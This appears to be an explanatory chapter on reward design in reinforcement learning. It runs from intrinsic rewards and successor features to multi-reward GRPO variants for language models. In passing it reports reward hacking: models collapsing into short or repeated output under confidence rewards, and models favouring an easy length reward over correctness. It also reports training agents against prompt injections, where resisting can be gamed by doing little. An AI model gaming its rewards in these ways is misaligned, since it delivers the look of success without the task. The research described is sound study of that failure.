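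A confidence reward strengthens what the model already tends to write, whereas a novelty bonus leads an agent towards what it hasn't learned. Suppose a model answers 12 to a problem seven times out of ten, but the correct answer is 15. *Majority voting*, which rewards the most common answer, makes the wrong answer more likely, though it would help if the model were usually right.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training on intrinsic rewards alone eventually collapsed, no matter how the researchers tuned the settings. They compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, and found three patterns of failure.

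| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty or majority voting | Performance declined slowly, without collapsing during one pass through the data |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became very short |
| Low entropy, averaged over tokens or the whole response | Responses filled up with repeated text |

The second failure occurs because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 2 tokens has a probability of 0.81, and one of 20 tokens has only 0.12. Averaging entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token, over the response's tokens removes the incentive to be brief. But after a phrase has appeared several times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so repeating it lowers the average.

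*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier work that, except under strong assumptions about what the model can already produce, intrinsic rewards generally do no better than rewards for correct answers and tend to lead to reward hacking or a loss of variety. The agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* could learn without the game's rewards because finding new rooms required many of the same actions as scoring points. Similarly, a language model's confidence is a useful guide only where its confident answers are usually correct.

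*Two is better than one* (2026) combines two rewards, one for agreement between answers and one for confidence, and adds a penalty to stop the model from becoming certain too early. This may delay a collapse or prevent some forms of it. However, a model that confidently repeats the same mistake scores well on both rewards, so someone still has to check its answers.

Other researchers keep a reward for correct answers and add an intrinsic one. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) does this with a common training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt is wrong, they all receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

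When all attempts at a problem receive the same reward for correctness, the added rewards can still distinguish between them. One of these measures how much the written reasoning changes the probabilities of the model's possible answers. The researchers report better results than competing methods for three models on five sets of maths problems, and the largest gains on the hardest sets, where attempts most often receive the same reward. But reasoning that makes a wrong answer more likely also changes the probabilities, so the reward for correct answers is still needed to identify which changes are improvements.

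## Sharing reward structure across tasks

When the robot switches from delivering parcels to collecting crates, only the reward changes. If it stores what it has learned about the streets separately from what it has learned about the reward, it can reuse most of its experience.

### Skills learned from surprises

In their 2004 paper on intrinsic motivation, Singh and colleagues used a reward for surprise to decide which skills an agent should practise. They tested it in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey, and two blocks that turned music on and off. The agent moved an eye and a hand, and could use an object once both were on it. The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while music was playing in the dark. Making it cry out took 14 steps, because the agent had to turn the light on to tell the blocks apart and then turn it off again.

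The researchers chose changes in light and sound as the events that would interest the agent. The first time such an event happened, the program created a new option (a skill with its own stopping condition) for bringing it about, and a model that predicted the option's result. From then on, the event earned an intrinsic reward of

$$r_{\text{int}} = \tau \left( 1 - P(\text{event} \mid s) \right)$$

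where $P$ is the predicted probability of the event and $\tau$ is a constant. If $\tau$ is 1, an event with a predicted probability of 0.2 earns 0.8, and once practice has raised the prediction to 0.9, it earns only 0.1. The agent then moves on to something else.

This reward affected only what the agent chose to do next. Each option learned from a separate pseudo-reward for reaching its event, plus any reward from the task, so the agent kept the skill of switching on the light after the light stopped being surprising. The agent learned to switch on the light first and to trigger the monkey last. It learned the harder skills quickly once it had the easier ones, because an option can use other options as actions.

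Singh and colleagues then gave an extrinsic reward for making the monkey cry out. Over 100 repetitions, an agent that also had the intrinsic reward did clearly better on average than one with only the extrinsic reward. They concluded that such skills help with a wide variety of tasks, but this experiment had only one task, and both agents could earn its reward from the start. The light and the sounds were also steps toward making the monkey cry out. If the researchers had chosen events unrelated to the monkey, practising them would probably have distracted the agent.

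### One value function for many goals

Each skill in the playroom had its own action values. A robot that serves hundreds of lockers would need hundreds of sets of values, even though the routes to neighbouring lockers are nearly the same. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) made the goal an input to the value function. $V(s, g)$ is the value of state $s$ when the goal is $g$, so one network can estimate values for every locker, including lockers the robot has never practised reaching.

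One part of their network turns the state into a short list of numbers, and another does the same for the goal. The network then combines the two lists into a value, for example by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. To train it, they put known values into a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They found a short list for each state and each goal that together reproduced the table, then trained each part of the network to produce its lists. This was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly.

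On small grids, a network trained on half of the possible goals gave useful values for the other half. It did less well on goals in a new area. After training on goals in three of four rooms, it scored 24 per cent on goals in the fourth, on a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is the best policy. When trained further on new goals, it performed well after 1,000 samples, while a network starting from scratch needed 100,000.

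Schaul and colleagues supplied correct values in these tests, so the hundredfold saving shows how well the network generalises, not how quickly a robot would learn by driving around. They also trained a network with a form of Q-learning, which was prone to instability and didn't reach the best policy. The network still generalised well if it had trained on about a quarter of the state-goal pairs.

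### Learning from failed attempts

A goal-conditioned robot still learns little if it rarely reaches its goals. Suppose it gets −1 for every step that doesn't end at the chosen locker and 0 for the step that does. If it sets out for the school and ends up at the church, every reward is −1 and it learns almost nothing about reaching the school, even though the trip is a useful example of how to reach the church.

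In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) store each trip twice, once with the original goal and its rewards, and once with the church as the goal, so that the last step earns 0 instead of −1. This works because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not where those actions lead. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal, as Q-learning can, and a program that can work out which goal a state satisfies.

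Hindsight Experience Replay first tested its method on a row of switches that the agent had to set to a given pattern, flipping one at a time. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent acting at random almost never reaches the right one. A deep Q-network alone solved the problem with up to 13 switches, and with hindsight replay it easily solved up to 50.

The main comparison used a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it stopped at a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. A standard algorithm for continuous movement solved none of them. Adding a novelty bonus based on visit counts helped a little with the puck. Adding hindsight replay solved all three almost perfectly when the program used four or eight states from later in the same episode as substitute goals. This was the best way to choose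 the goals, and the only one that solved the puck task almost perfectly.

To help with the lifting task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out this special start, and its hindsight replay baseline always failed at lifting. If the arm never lifts the box, every place the box reaches is on the table, so relabelling produces no examples of lifting. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they didn't need the special start if some of the original targets were on the table and others were in the air.

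Hindsight replay also helped when only one target mattered, but the arm learned faster when it trained on many. Rewards based on the distance between the object and the target worked poorly, with or without hindsight replay. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because inaccurate pushes reduced its reward. The distance rewards replaced the reward for success instead of adding to it, so the result doesn't show that potential-based shaping would have failed.

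One trained policy then controlled a real arm and lifted the box in two of five attempts. After the researchers retrained it with noise added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

### Successor features

A goal such as "reach the church" has one desired outcome, but many jobs combine several outcomes at different prices. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every task's reward is a weighted sum of the same *features*:

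$$r = \boldsymbol{\phi} \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

The feature vector $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ records what happened in a step, such as (1, 0) for a north parcel and (0, 1) for a south parcel. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ are the task's prices. For any fixed policy $\pi$, the prices move outside the expected sum:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \boldsymbol{\phi}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \boldsymbol{\phi}_t\right] \cdot \mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s, a) \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

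The vector $\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s, a)$ contains the *successor features*, which are the expected discounted totals of the features if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. An ordinary algorithm for learning action values can learn them if the designer replaces the rewards with features. When prices change, the robot keeps $\boldsymbol{\psi}$ and replaces $\mathbf{w}$. If nobody tells it the new prices, it can estimate them from the rewards it receives with standard regression.

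Suppose the robot knows three policies from the ten-step shift, whose undiscounted totals of north and south parcels are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The company now earns 1 for each north parcel but loses 1 for each south parcel, so the new task is $\mathbf{w} = (1, -1)$. The robot can score all three policies without making any deliveries.

| Known policy | Parcels | $\mathbf{w} = (1, -1)$ | $\mathbf{w} = (0.5, 0.5)$ | Smaller total |
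|---|---|---|---|---|
| North only | (10, 0) | **10** | **5** | 0 |
| Both districts | (4, 4) | 0 | 4 | **4** |
| South only | (0, 10) | −10 | **5** | 0 |

"Maximise the smaller total" is not a task of this form. To put (4, 4) ahead of both other policies, the weights for both districts must be negative, but a robot that stayed in the depot would then score even higher. Mertens and colleagues explain that a designer can include a nonlinear utility of a single step by adding it as another feature, but standard successor features can't apply a nonlinear utility to totals.

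### Combining known policies

The robot doesn't have to pick one policy for the whole shift. With *generalised policy improvement*, it evaluates every known policy in its present state and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \; \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi_i}(s, a) \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

Suppose the robot carries one parcel for a north locker two steps from the depot and one for a south locker three steps away in the other direction. One known policy delivers the north parcel and then waits, and the other does the same with the south parcel. The new task gives a reward of 10 for each delivery. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first policy has a value of 9 at the start and the second 8.1, so the robot drives north. After that delivery, the first policy has a value of 0 and the second about 6.6, so the robot drives south. It makes both deliveries,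 which neither known policy does, for a total discounted reward of about 14.3.

Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy is at least as good as every known policy, from every state. If the estimated values are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the combined policy can fall short of the best known policy by at most $2\epsilon / (1 - \gamma)$. The guarantee holds because each value the robot compares belongs to a policy it could follow, unlike the sums that kept it waiting between two parcels.

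The combined policy may still be worse than the best one for the new task. If the known policies are optimal for tasks with weights $\mathbf{w}_j$, Barreto and colleagues bound the loss by

$$\frac{2}{1 - \gamma} \left( \phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_j \rVert + \epsilon \right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a feature vector. If the robot has the best policy for (1, 0), delivers at most one parcel per step and makes no errors, the bound for a new task of (0.9, 0.1) is about 2.8 with a discount factor of 0.9. For (1, −1) the bound is 20, which rules out nothing, because returns on that task can only be between −10 and 10. Yet the north-only policy is already the best one for it.

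In their first experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal while picking up three kinds of object, whose rewards changed 250 times. The agent with successor features collected on average more than twice as much reward as one that reused old policies by an earlier method, which in turn collected about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In the second, a simulated arm trained on four target positions also improved on eight others. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the researchers had already given the agent what it needed to describe the eight new tasks.

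### The same problem as weighing objectives

If we treat the features as objectives, $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ is a reward vector and $\boldsymbol{\psi}$ is the vector of action values from multi-objective learning. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) used this equivalence to work out that a robot should prepare for unknown future tasks by learning a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every weighted sum of the objectives. They proved that generalised policy improvement over such a set is optimal, with no further training, for every new task whose reward is one of these weighted sums. Their algorithm chooses which weights to train on next until the set is complete, and it outperformed competing methods in their experiments.

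Their proof covers weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1. For these weights, the north-only and south-only policies are enough in the ten-step shift. The proof doesn't cover the task (1, −1) as written, but the designer can make it fit by adding a third feature that is −1 for each south parcel. The weights are then (0.5, 0, 0.5), which only halves every reward. However, the robot may need more policies. For example, if a future task could penalise every parcel, the set would have to include staying in the depot.

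### Acting on a new reward without further training

A company can't list a feature for everything it may one day care about. The designer could instead give every state its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, though a town with a million states would then need a million features. Weights on these features could represent any reward that depends only on the state, as Mertens and colleagues note. The successor features would be the expected discounted number of visits to each state, known as the *successor measure*.

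*Forward-backward representations* compress this information. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as a low-rank factorisation, which means that two short lists of numbers replace one very large table. The forward network $F$ describes where an action leads under a policy, and the backward network $B$ describes the state the robot may reach. If $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data in which the robot was in state $s'$, the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ is approximately $\rho(s')\, F(s, a, z) \cdot B(s')$. Multiplying by the reward in each state and adding up gives

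$$Q(s, a) \approx F(s, a, z) \cdot z, \qquad z = \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\, r(s')\, B(s')$$

The list $z$ summarises the reward and identifies the policy to use. During pretraining, the program tries many values of $z$ and trains a policy for each to take the action with the highest $F(s, a, z) \cdot z$. When the company later specifies a reward, the program calculates $z$ from recorded states and follows the matching policy. Without this link between rewards and policies, the program might need a search that takes a lot of computation.

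For example, suppose the recorded data contain the depot, a north locker and a south locker equally often, and $B$ is (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), respectively. A reward of 10 at the north locker and −10 at the south locker gives $z = (10, -10)$. If $F$ for driving north is (0.9, 0), its value is 9.

Researchers call acting on a new reward in this way *zero-shot* reinforcement learning, and they call an agent pretrained for it a *behavioural foundation model*. The company still has to define the task well enough to calculate the reward for a sample of recorded states.

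*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the approach to humanoid robots. Its model trained in simulation without task rewards, using unlabelled recordings of human movement. Users can then give it a reward to maximise or a movement to copy, with no training for that task. The recordings also kept its policies close to human motion, so its results don't come from the forward-backward method alone.

Other recent work has tried to make pretraining more reliable. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that biased value estimates can cause a policy to merely imitate its training data instead of shifting towards better actions. It reports better zero-shot performance from new architectures for $F$ and $B$. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) tests a simpler way to learn features, by predicting a compressed description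 of the next state. Used alone, this made the descriptions of different states increasingly similar, and the agent did badly on new tasks. Adding a term that kept the features distinct made the method competitive with more complicated ones, which suggests that some of their complexity may be unnecessary.

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (September 2026) also points to uses of such models beyond acting on a new reward, including imitating behavior from a few demonstrations and adapting quickly with a little practice.

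### Missing features

Parcel counts contain no information about noise, so no weights on north and south parcels can express a reward for keeping quiet at night. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) showed that some performance guarantees remain for rewards that the features can't express exactly. These guarantees help if the new reward is close to one the robot knows, but not much with one for quietness.

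Learned features reduce the need to predict what will matter, but a small set of them can't preserve every difference between states. If $B$ is almost the same for two neighbouring lockers, a reward at one will also draw the robot to the other. Information can also be missing from the robot's observations, because a delivery robot can't see round corners. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) points out that the standard setting assumes the agent observes the full state.

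### Changed dynamics and learned rewards

Successor features describe what a policy collects on the streets as they were during training. If a bridge closes, the company's prices are still right but the predicted parcel counts are wrong, and the robot may choose a policy that now delivers nothing. The robot then has to relearn $\boldsymbol{\psi}$, although it can keep $\mathbf{w}$. The same limit applies to behavioural foundation models, which *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines as agents trained for one fixed environment.

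A reward function may transfer across such a change better than a policy. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) studied the optimal reward problem, which is to find the reward that makes a learning agent most successful. Their method has an inner loop, in which an agent learns for a whole lifetime from an intrinsic reward that a neural network produces, and an outer loop, which adjusts that network so that later agents will collect more extrinsic reward over their lifetimes. Each new agent starts with an untrained policy but uses the improved reward.

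For the delivery robot, such a network might learn to reward reaching the hook until the robot has the key. If a repair then reversed the steering, an inherited policy of turning left would send the robot the wrong way. The hook would still be worth reaching, so the reward would help the robot learn the new way there. Zheng and colleagues found that their learned rewards, unlike the policies they compared them with, transferred to environments with changed dynamics and to other kinds of learning agent. They describe the rewards as capturing what to do rather than how to do it. The new agent still has to learn how, and the outer loop needs many lifetimes of experience, which is much easier to provide in a simulator than on a street.

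### Interference between tasks

Training a shared network on one task can also make it worse at another. The robot arm learned faster with many targets, but the 32 policies that shared a network in Never Give Up interfered with one another.

Barreto and colleagues' first agent avoided overwriting old knowledge by storing separate successor features for every task. This takes more memory with each new task, so they suggest storing a new set only when the task's weights are far enough from those of every stored task. But distance is an imperfect guide. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would store a new set for (1, −1), even though the policy it already had for (1, 0) was the best possible for the new task.

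## Several rewards in language-model training

Suppose the delivery company trains a language model to answer customers and operate the lockers through software. Its answers have to be correct, its commands have to follow the format the software accepts, and its replies should be short because long ones cost money. It must also refuse to tell one customer where another lives. The company can write a reward for each of these requirements, and one network has to learn from all of them.

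A program can compute some of these rewards, such as one for the correct format of a command. Others need a judgement from a reward model or from a second language model with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for a good answer. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used seven rewards to train models to write code. The rewards were for correct formatting, valid syntax, compiling, running without errors, passing every test, running fast and having a structure similar to a reference solution.

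### Earlier designs

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) originally used one reward model trained on people's comparisons of whole answers. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models for irrelevant text, false statements and missing information, and could reward a single sentence instead of the whole answer.

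*Safe RLHF*, from the same year, uses a reward model to score how helpful an answer is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is. Training maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, using a Lagrange multiplier like the one for the robot's safety limit.

*Rewarded soups*, also from 2023, lets the user choose the trade-off after training. Developers start from one model, train a separate copy on each reward, and then average the copies' parameters:

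$$\theta = \lambda\, \theta_1 + (1 - \lambda)\, \theta_2$$

If $\theta_1$ comes from training for helpfulness and $\theta_2$ from training for brevity, a user can get shorter answers by lowering $\lambda$. This works only if the copies stay similar enough that averaging their parameters produces a working model.

### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

Most recent work uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers. The advantage of answer $j$ is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

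$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one answer out of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.5 and the others −0.5. Training makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the others less likely. The group's average serves as the baseline, so developers don't need a second network to estimate values.

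When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up for each answer and apply the same formula to the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lose information about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose the model writes two answers and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are (0, 1) and the advantages are (−0.71, 0.71). If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are (0, 2), but the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size.

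We could leave out the division. The advantages are then (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1), so the second answer gets twice as much credit for earning both rewards as for earning one. But Liu and colleagues found that with larger groups, this preserved only slightly more distinctions between combinations of rewards than keeping the division did.

### Normalising each reward first

Their own method, *Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization* (GDPO), applies the GRPO formula to each reward separately and then adds up the results:

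$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

A reward adds 0 to the advantage if all the answers have the same value for it. With equal weights, two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 get advantages of ±0.71 because they differ on one reward, while answers with totals of 0 and 2 get ±1.41 because they differ on both and each reward contributes 0.71. A final step subtracts the batch's average advantage and divides by the standard deviation of the batch's advantages, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

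With equal weights, GDPO gives no signal in the example that Liu and colleagues use to support another claim, that it can learn from groups in which every total is the same. Three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but the normalised values are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first reward and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second, which cancel. This happens whenever each answer earns exactly one of two binary rewards. Unequal weights would produce a signal in both GDPO and GRPO.

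With more rewards, GDPO can give different advantages to answers with equal totals. Suppose one answer earns only reward A, another earns only B, and two others earn only C. The first two answers then have advantages of 0.13 and the last two −0.13, because GDPO gives more credit for a reward that fewer answers earn. This preference may be unintended, so having more distinct advantages isn't necessarily an improvement.

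In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) proposed the same per-reward normalisation without the batch step. They used it to train a model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars in photographs. With rewards for format and accuracy, the method raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points over GRPO.

### Tool calling and short mathematical answers

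Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on *tool calling*, in which a model writes commands for other software. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows averages over five training runs for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B | Correct format, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Correct format, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
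| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the small model did not learn the format at all. A possible reason is that format affects the reward much less than correctness does. When the answers in a group differ only in format, their rewards are at most 1 point apart, while correctness can separate them by 6. Dividing by the standard deviation scales up the small difference, which may otherwise be too weak to have much effect.

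He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, ran a similar comparison on a newer edition of the benchmark. GDPO again scored higher than GRPO with the smaller model (33.8 against 32.6 per cent), but it scored lower with the larger one (35.6 against 36.3 per cent).

Liu and colleagues' second test used maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets. It includes results for all three models on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems. The last four rows are the cases where GRPO was more accurate than GDPO.

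| Test and model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |
| MATH, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.6% (26.0%) | 94.1% (0.5%) | 93.9% (0.1%) |
| Olympiad, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 58.2% (60.6%) | 60.2% (1.1%) | 59.7% (0.4%) |
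| AMC, Qwen3-4B | 84.5% (33.9%) | 85.2% (0.7%) | 84.3% (0.1%) |
| Minerva, Qwen3-4B | 50.7% (9.1%) | 52.4% (0.3%) | 51.9% (0.1%) |

Across three models and five tests, GDPO gave higher accuracy than GRPO in ten comparisons, lower accuracy in four, and the same in one. It produced fewer answers over the length limit in all fifteen. But on AIME, training with either method made every model less accurate. With GDPO, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 63.7 to 56.9 per cent, though its answers became much shorter. A company that cares mainly about difficult problems might prefer the model without this training.

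### Why a lower weight changed so little

Both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. Liu and colleagues then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share rose clearly only at 0.25.

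Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to pursue the easier reward whatever its weight. For example, suppose a model solves a hard problem 10 per cent of the time with a short answer and 40 per cent of the time with a long one. If $w$ is the weight on the length reward, a short answer has an expected reward of $0.1 + w$ and a long one 0.4. The short answer is better for any weight above 0.3, so weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 all favour short answers. Similarly, every north weight from 0.51 to 1 kept the robot in the north.

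Another problem with GRPO is that it can cancel a reward's weight. If every answer in a group is wrong, the totals differ only in the length reward, so each is 0 or the weight $w$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes $w$. On these problems, a weight of 0.25 pushes the model towards short answers as hard as a weight of 1. This can't explain the whole result, because GDPO also responded little to the change, even though it applies its weights after normalising.

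### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

A *conditioned reward* is paid only if another reward reaches a set level. Here the model earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct. With a correctness reward $c$ and a length reward $\ell$, each 0 or 1, the total becomes

$$r = c + w\, c\, \ell$$

On the hard problem, a short answer now has an expected reward of $0.1 \times (1 + w)$, or 0.2 with a weight of 1. The long answer still has an expected reward of 0.4, so the model should write the long one. On an easy problem that the model solves 90 per cent of the time with a short answer and 92 per cent with a long one, the expected rewards are 1.8 for the short answer and 0.92 for the long one. The combined reward therefore favours short answers where they are nearly as accurate as long ones.

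With GDPO and the conditioned reward, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 57.7 per cent on AIME, compared with 53.1 per cent under the ordinary length reward and 55.4 per cent before training. The conditioned reward raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, still far below the 85.6 per cent before training. With GRPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, but 29.2 per cent of answers were over the limit, and accuracy fell slightly on three of the other four tests. The conditioned reward also made the effect of changing the weight more predictable. As the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, the share of long answers rose steadily under both methods.

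The total now applies a nonlinear rule to each answer before averaging, as the ESR criterion does, so it is no longer a weighted sum of the two original rewards. The rule also has a drawback. A wrong answer gets no reward however short it is, so the model isn't rewarded for giving up early on problems it can't solve.

An experiment on programming problems added a third reward, given for code that runs without errors. For the model trained with GDPO, this reduced the share of programs that had errors when run on all four benchmarks, from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent on one. But the average share of tests that its programs passed also fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. A program can run without errors and still give the wrong output, so the extra reward was only partly aligned with the main goal.

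### CorrGRPO and the size of the update

Hu and colleagues see a different problem in GRPO. The variance of a total is the sum of the rewards' variances and covariances, so a reward with a wide range can determine most of the standard deviation. In one of their examples, a single reward accounts for about 91 per cent of the variance, although two smaller rewards are almost perfectly correlated. Their method, *CorrGRPO*, replaces the covariances with correlations $\rho_{km}$:

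$$A_j = \frac{\sum_k \left( r_{k,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k) \right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,m} \rho_{km}}}$$

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1, or 0 if the reward doesn't vary in the group.

With two rewards that both vary, the denominator is $\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The denominator is about 1.95 when $\rho = 0.9$ and about 0.45 when $\rho = -0.9$. The same difference in total reward therefore produces an update more than four times as large when the rewards conflict as when they agree.

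CorrGRPO doesn't solve the problem that motivated GDPO. It still gives advantages of ±0.5 for both the totals (0, 1) and the totals (0, 2), because the denominator is 1 when only one reward varies and 2 when both vary together. As Hu and colleagues show in an appendix, their formula multiplies all of GRPO's advantages in a group by the same positive number. It can therefore change how much one prompt counts compared with another, but not which answers to a prompt get higher advantages.

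They nevertheless got good results when they trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models on programming problems. CorrGRPO had the highest average success rate across four benchmarks at every model size. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the averages were 51.5 per cent with CorrGRPO, 48.9 with GDPO, 47.3 with GRPO and 47.6 before training. But on the benchmark that matched the training data, 85.5 per cent of that model's programs ran without errors after GRPO and only 80.7 per cent after CorrGRPO, the same as before training. On one benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse after CorrGRPO than after GRPO, and slightly worse than before training.

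They also trained agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. The agents received one reward for finishing the task and another for resisting the attack. An agent can earn the second reward by doing very little. On a benchmark the agents hadn't trained on, GRPO reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's success on ordinary tasks from 64.8 to 30.0 per cent, while CorrGRPO reduced it to 59.8 per cent. On a third benchmark, attacks on that model succeeded 13.5 per cent of the time after GRPO and 6.2 per cent after CorrGRPO.

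When only one reward varies in a group, CorrGRPO is the same as GRPO without the standard deviation. The main comparisons don't include this simpler method, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the correlations.

### Moving weight to rewards the model hasn't learned

He et al. argue that fixed weights are a mistake because a model learns different rewards at different speeds. In their tool-calling runs with GRPO, correctness rose quickly and levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while format improved later. Once most answers score about the same on a reward, the small differences that remain may be noise. GDPO then enlarges these differences by dividing them by a small standard deviation.

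Their method, *Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting* (SAW), measures how widely each reward varies in the current batch, relative to its mean:

$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_m \text{CV}_m}$$

This ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is called the *coefficient of variation*. Suppose 90 per cent of answers have the right format and 20 per cent are correct. The coefficients are about 0.33 and 2, so format gets a weight of 0.14 and correctness gets 0.86. A developer can apply these weights to the rewards in GRPO, or multiply them by the number of rewards and apply them to the separate advantages in GDPO.

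SAW improved tool-calling accuracy only slightly. Added to GRPO, it raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.1 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. Added to GDPO, it raised accuracy by 0.2 and 1.0 points, respectively. But it lengthened each training step by less than 3 per cent, while a method based on comparing gradients lengthened it by 159 to 189 per cent and usually did no better.

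He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time. They also note that the coefficient of variation depends on where a reward's zero is. A reward that can be negative must first be shifted upwards, which changes its weight. For example, rewards with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 have a coefficient of 1, but adding 3 to every reward lowers the coefficient to 0.25.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the average reward itself. Their saturation $s_k$ is 0 if the batch average for reward $k$ is at the bottom of its possible range and 1 if it is at the top. They normalise each reward as GDPO does and multiply the result by

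$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k (1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how quickly a reward loses weight as the model improves on it. If $\gamma$ is 0, the method is the same as GDPO.

The methods can assign different advantages to the same answer. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem. Seven are correct and short, one is correct but too long, and eight are wrong and short. The table shows the advantage each method assigns to each kind of answer, with equal starting weights and before any final batch step. The values assume that the whole batch has the same success rates as this group.

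| Method | Correct and short | Correct but too long | Wrong and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.10 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.46 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| GDPO | 1.22 | −2.78 | −0.72 |
| GDPO with SAW | 1.64 | 0.00 | −1.44 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 0.61 | 0.11 | −0.54 |
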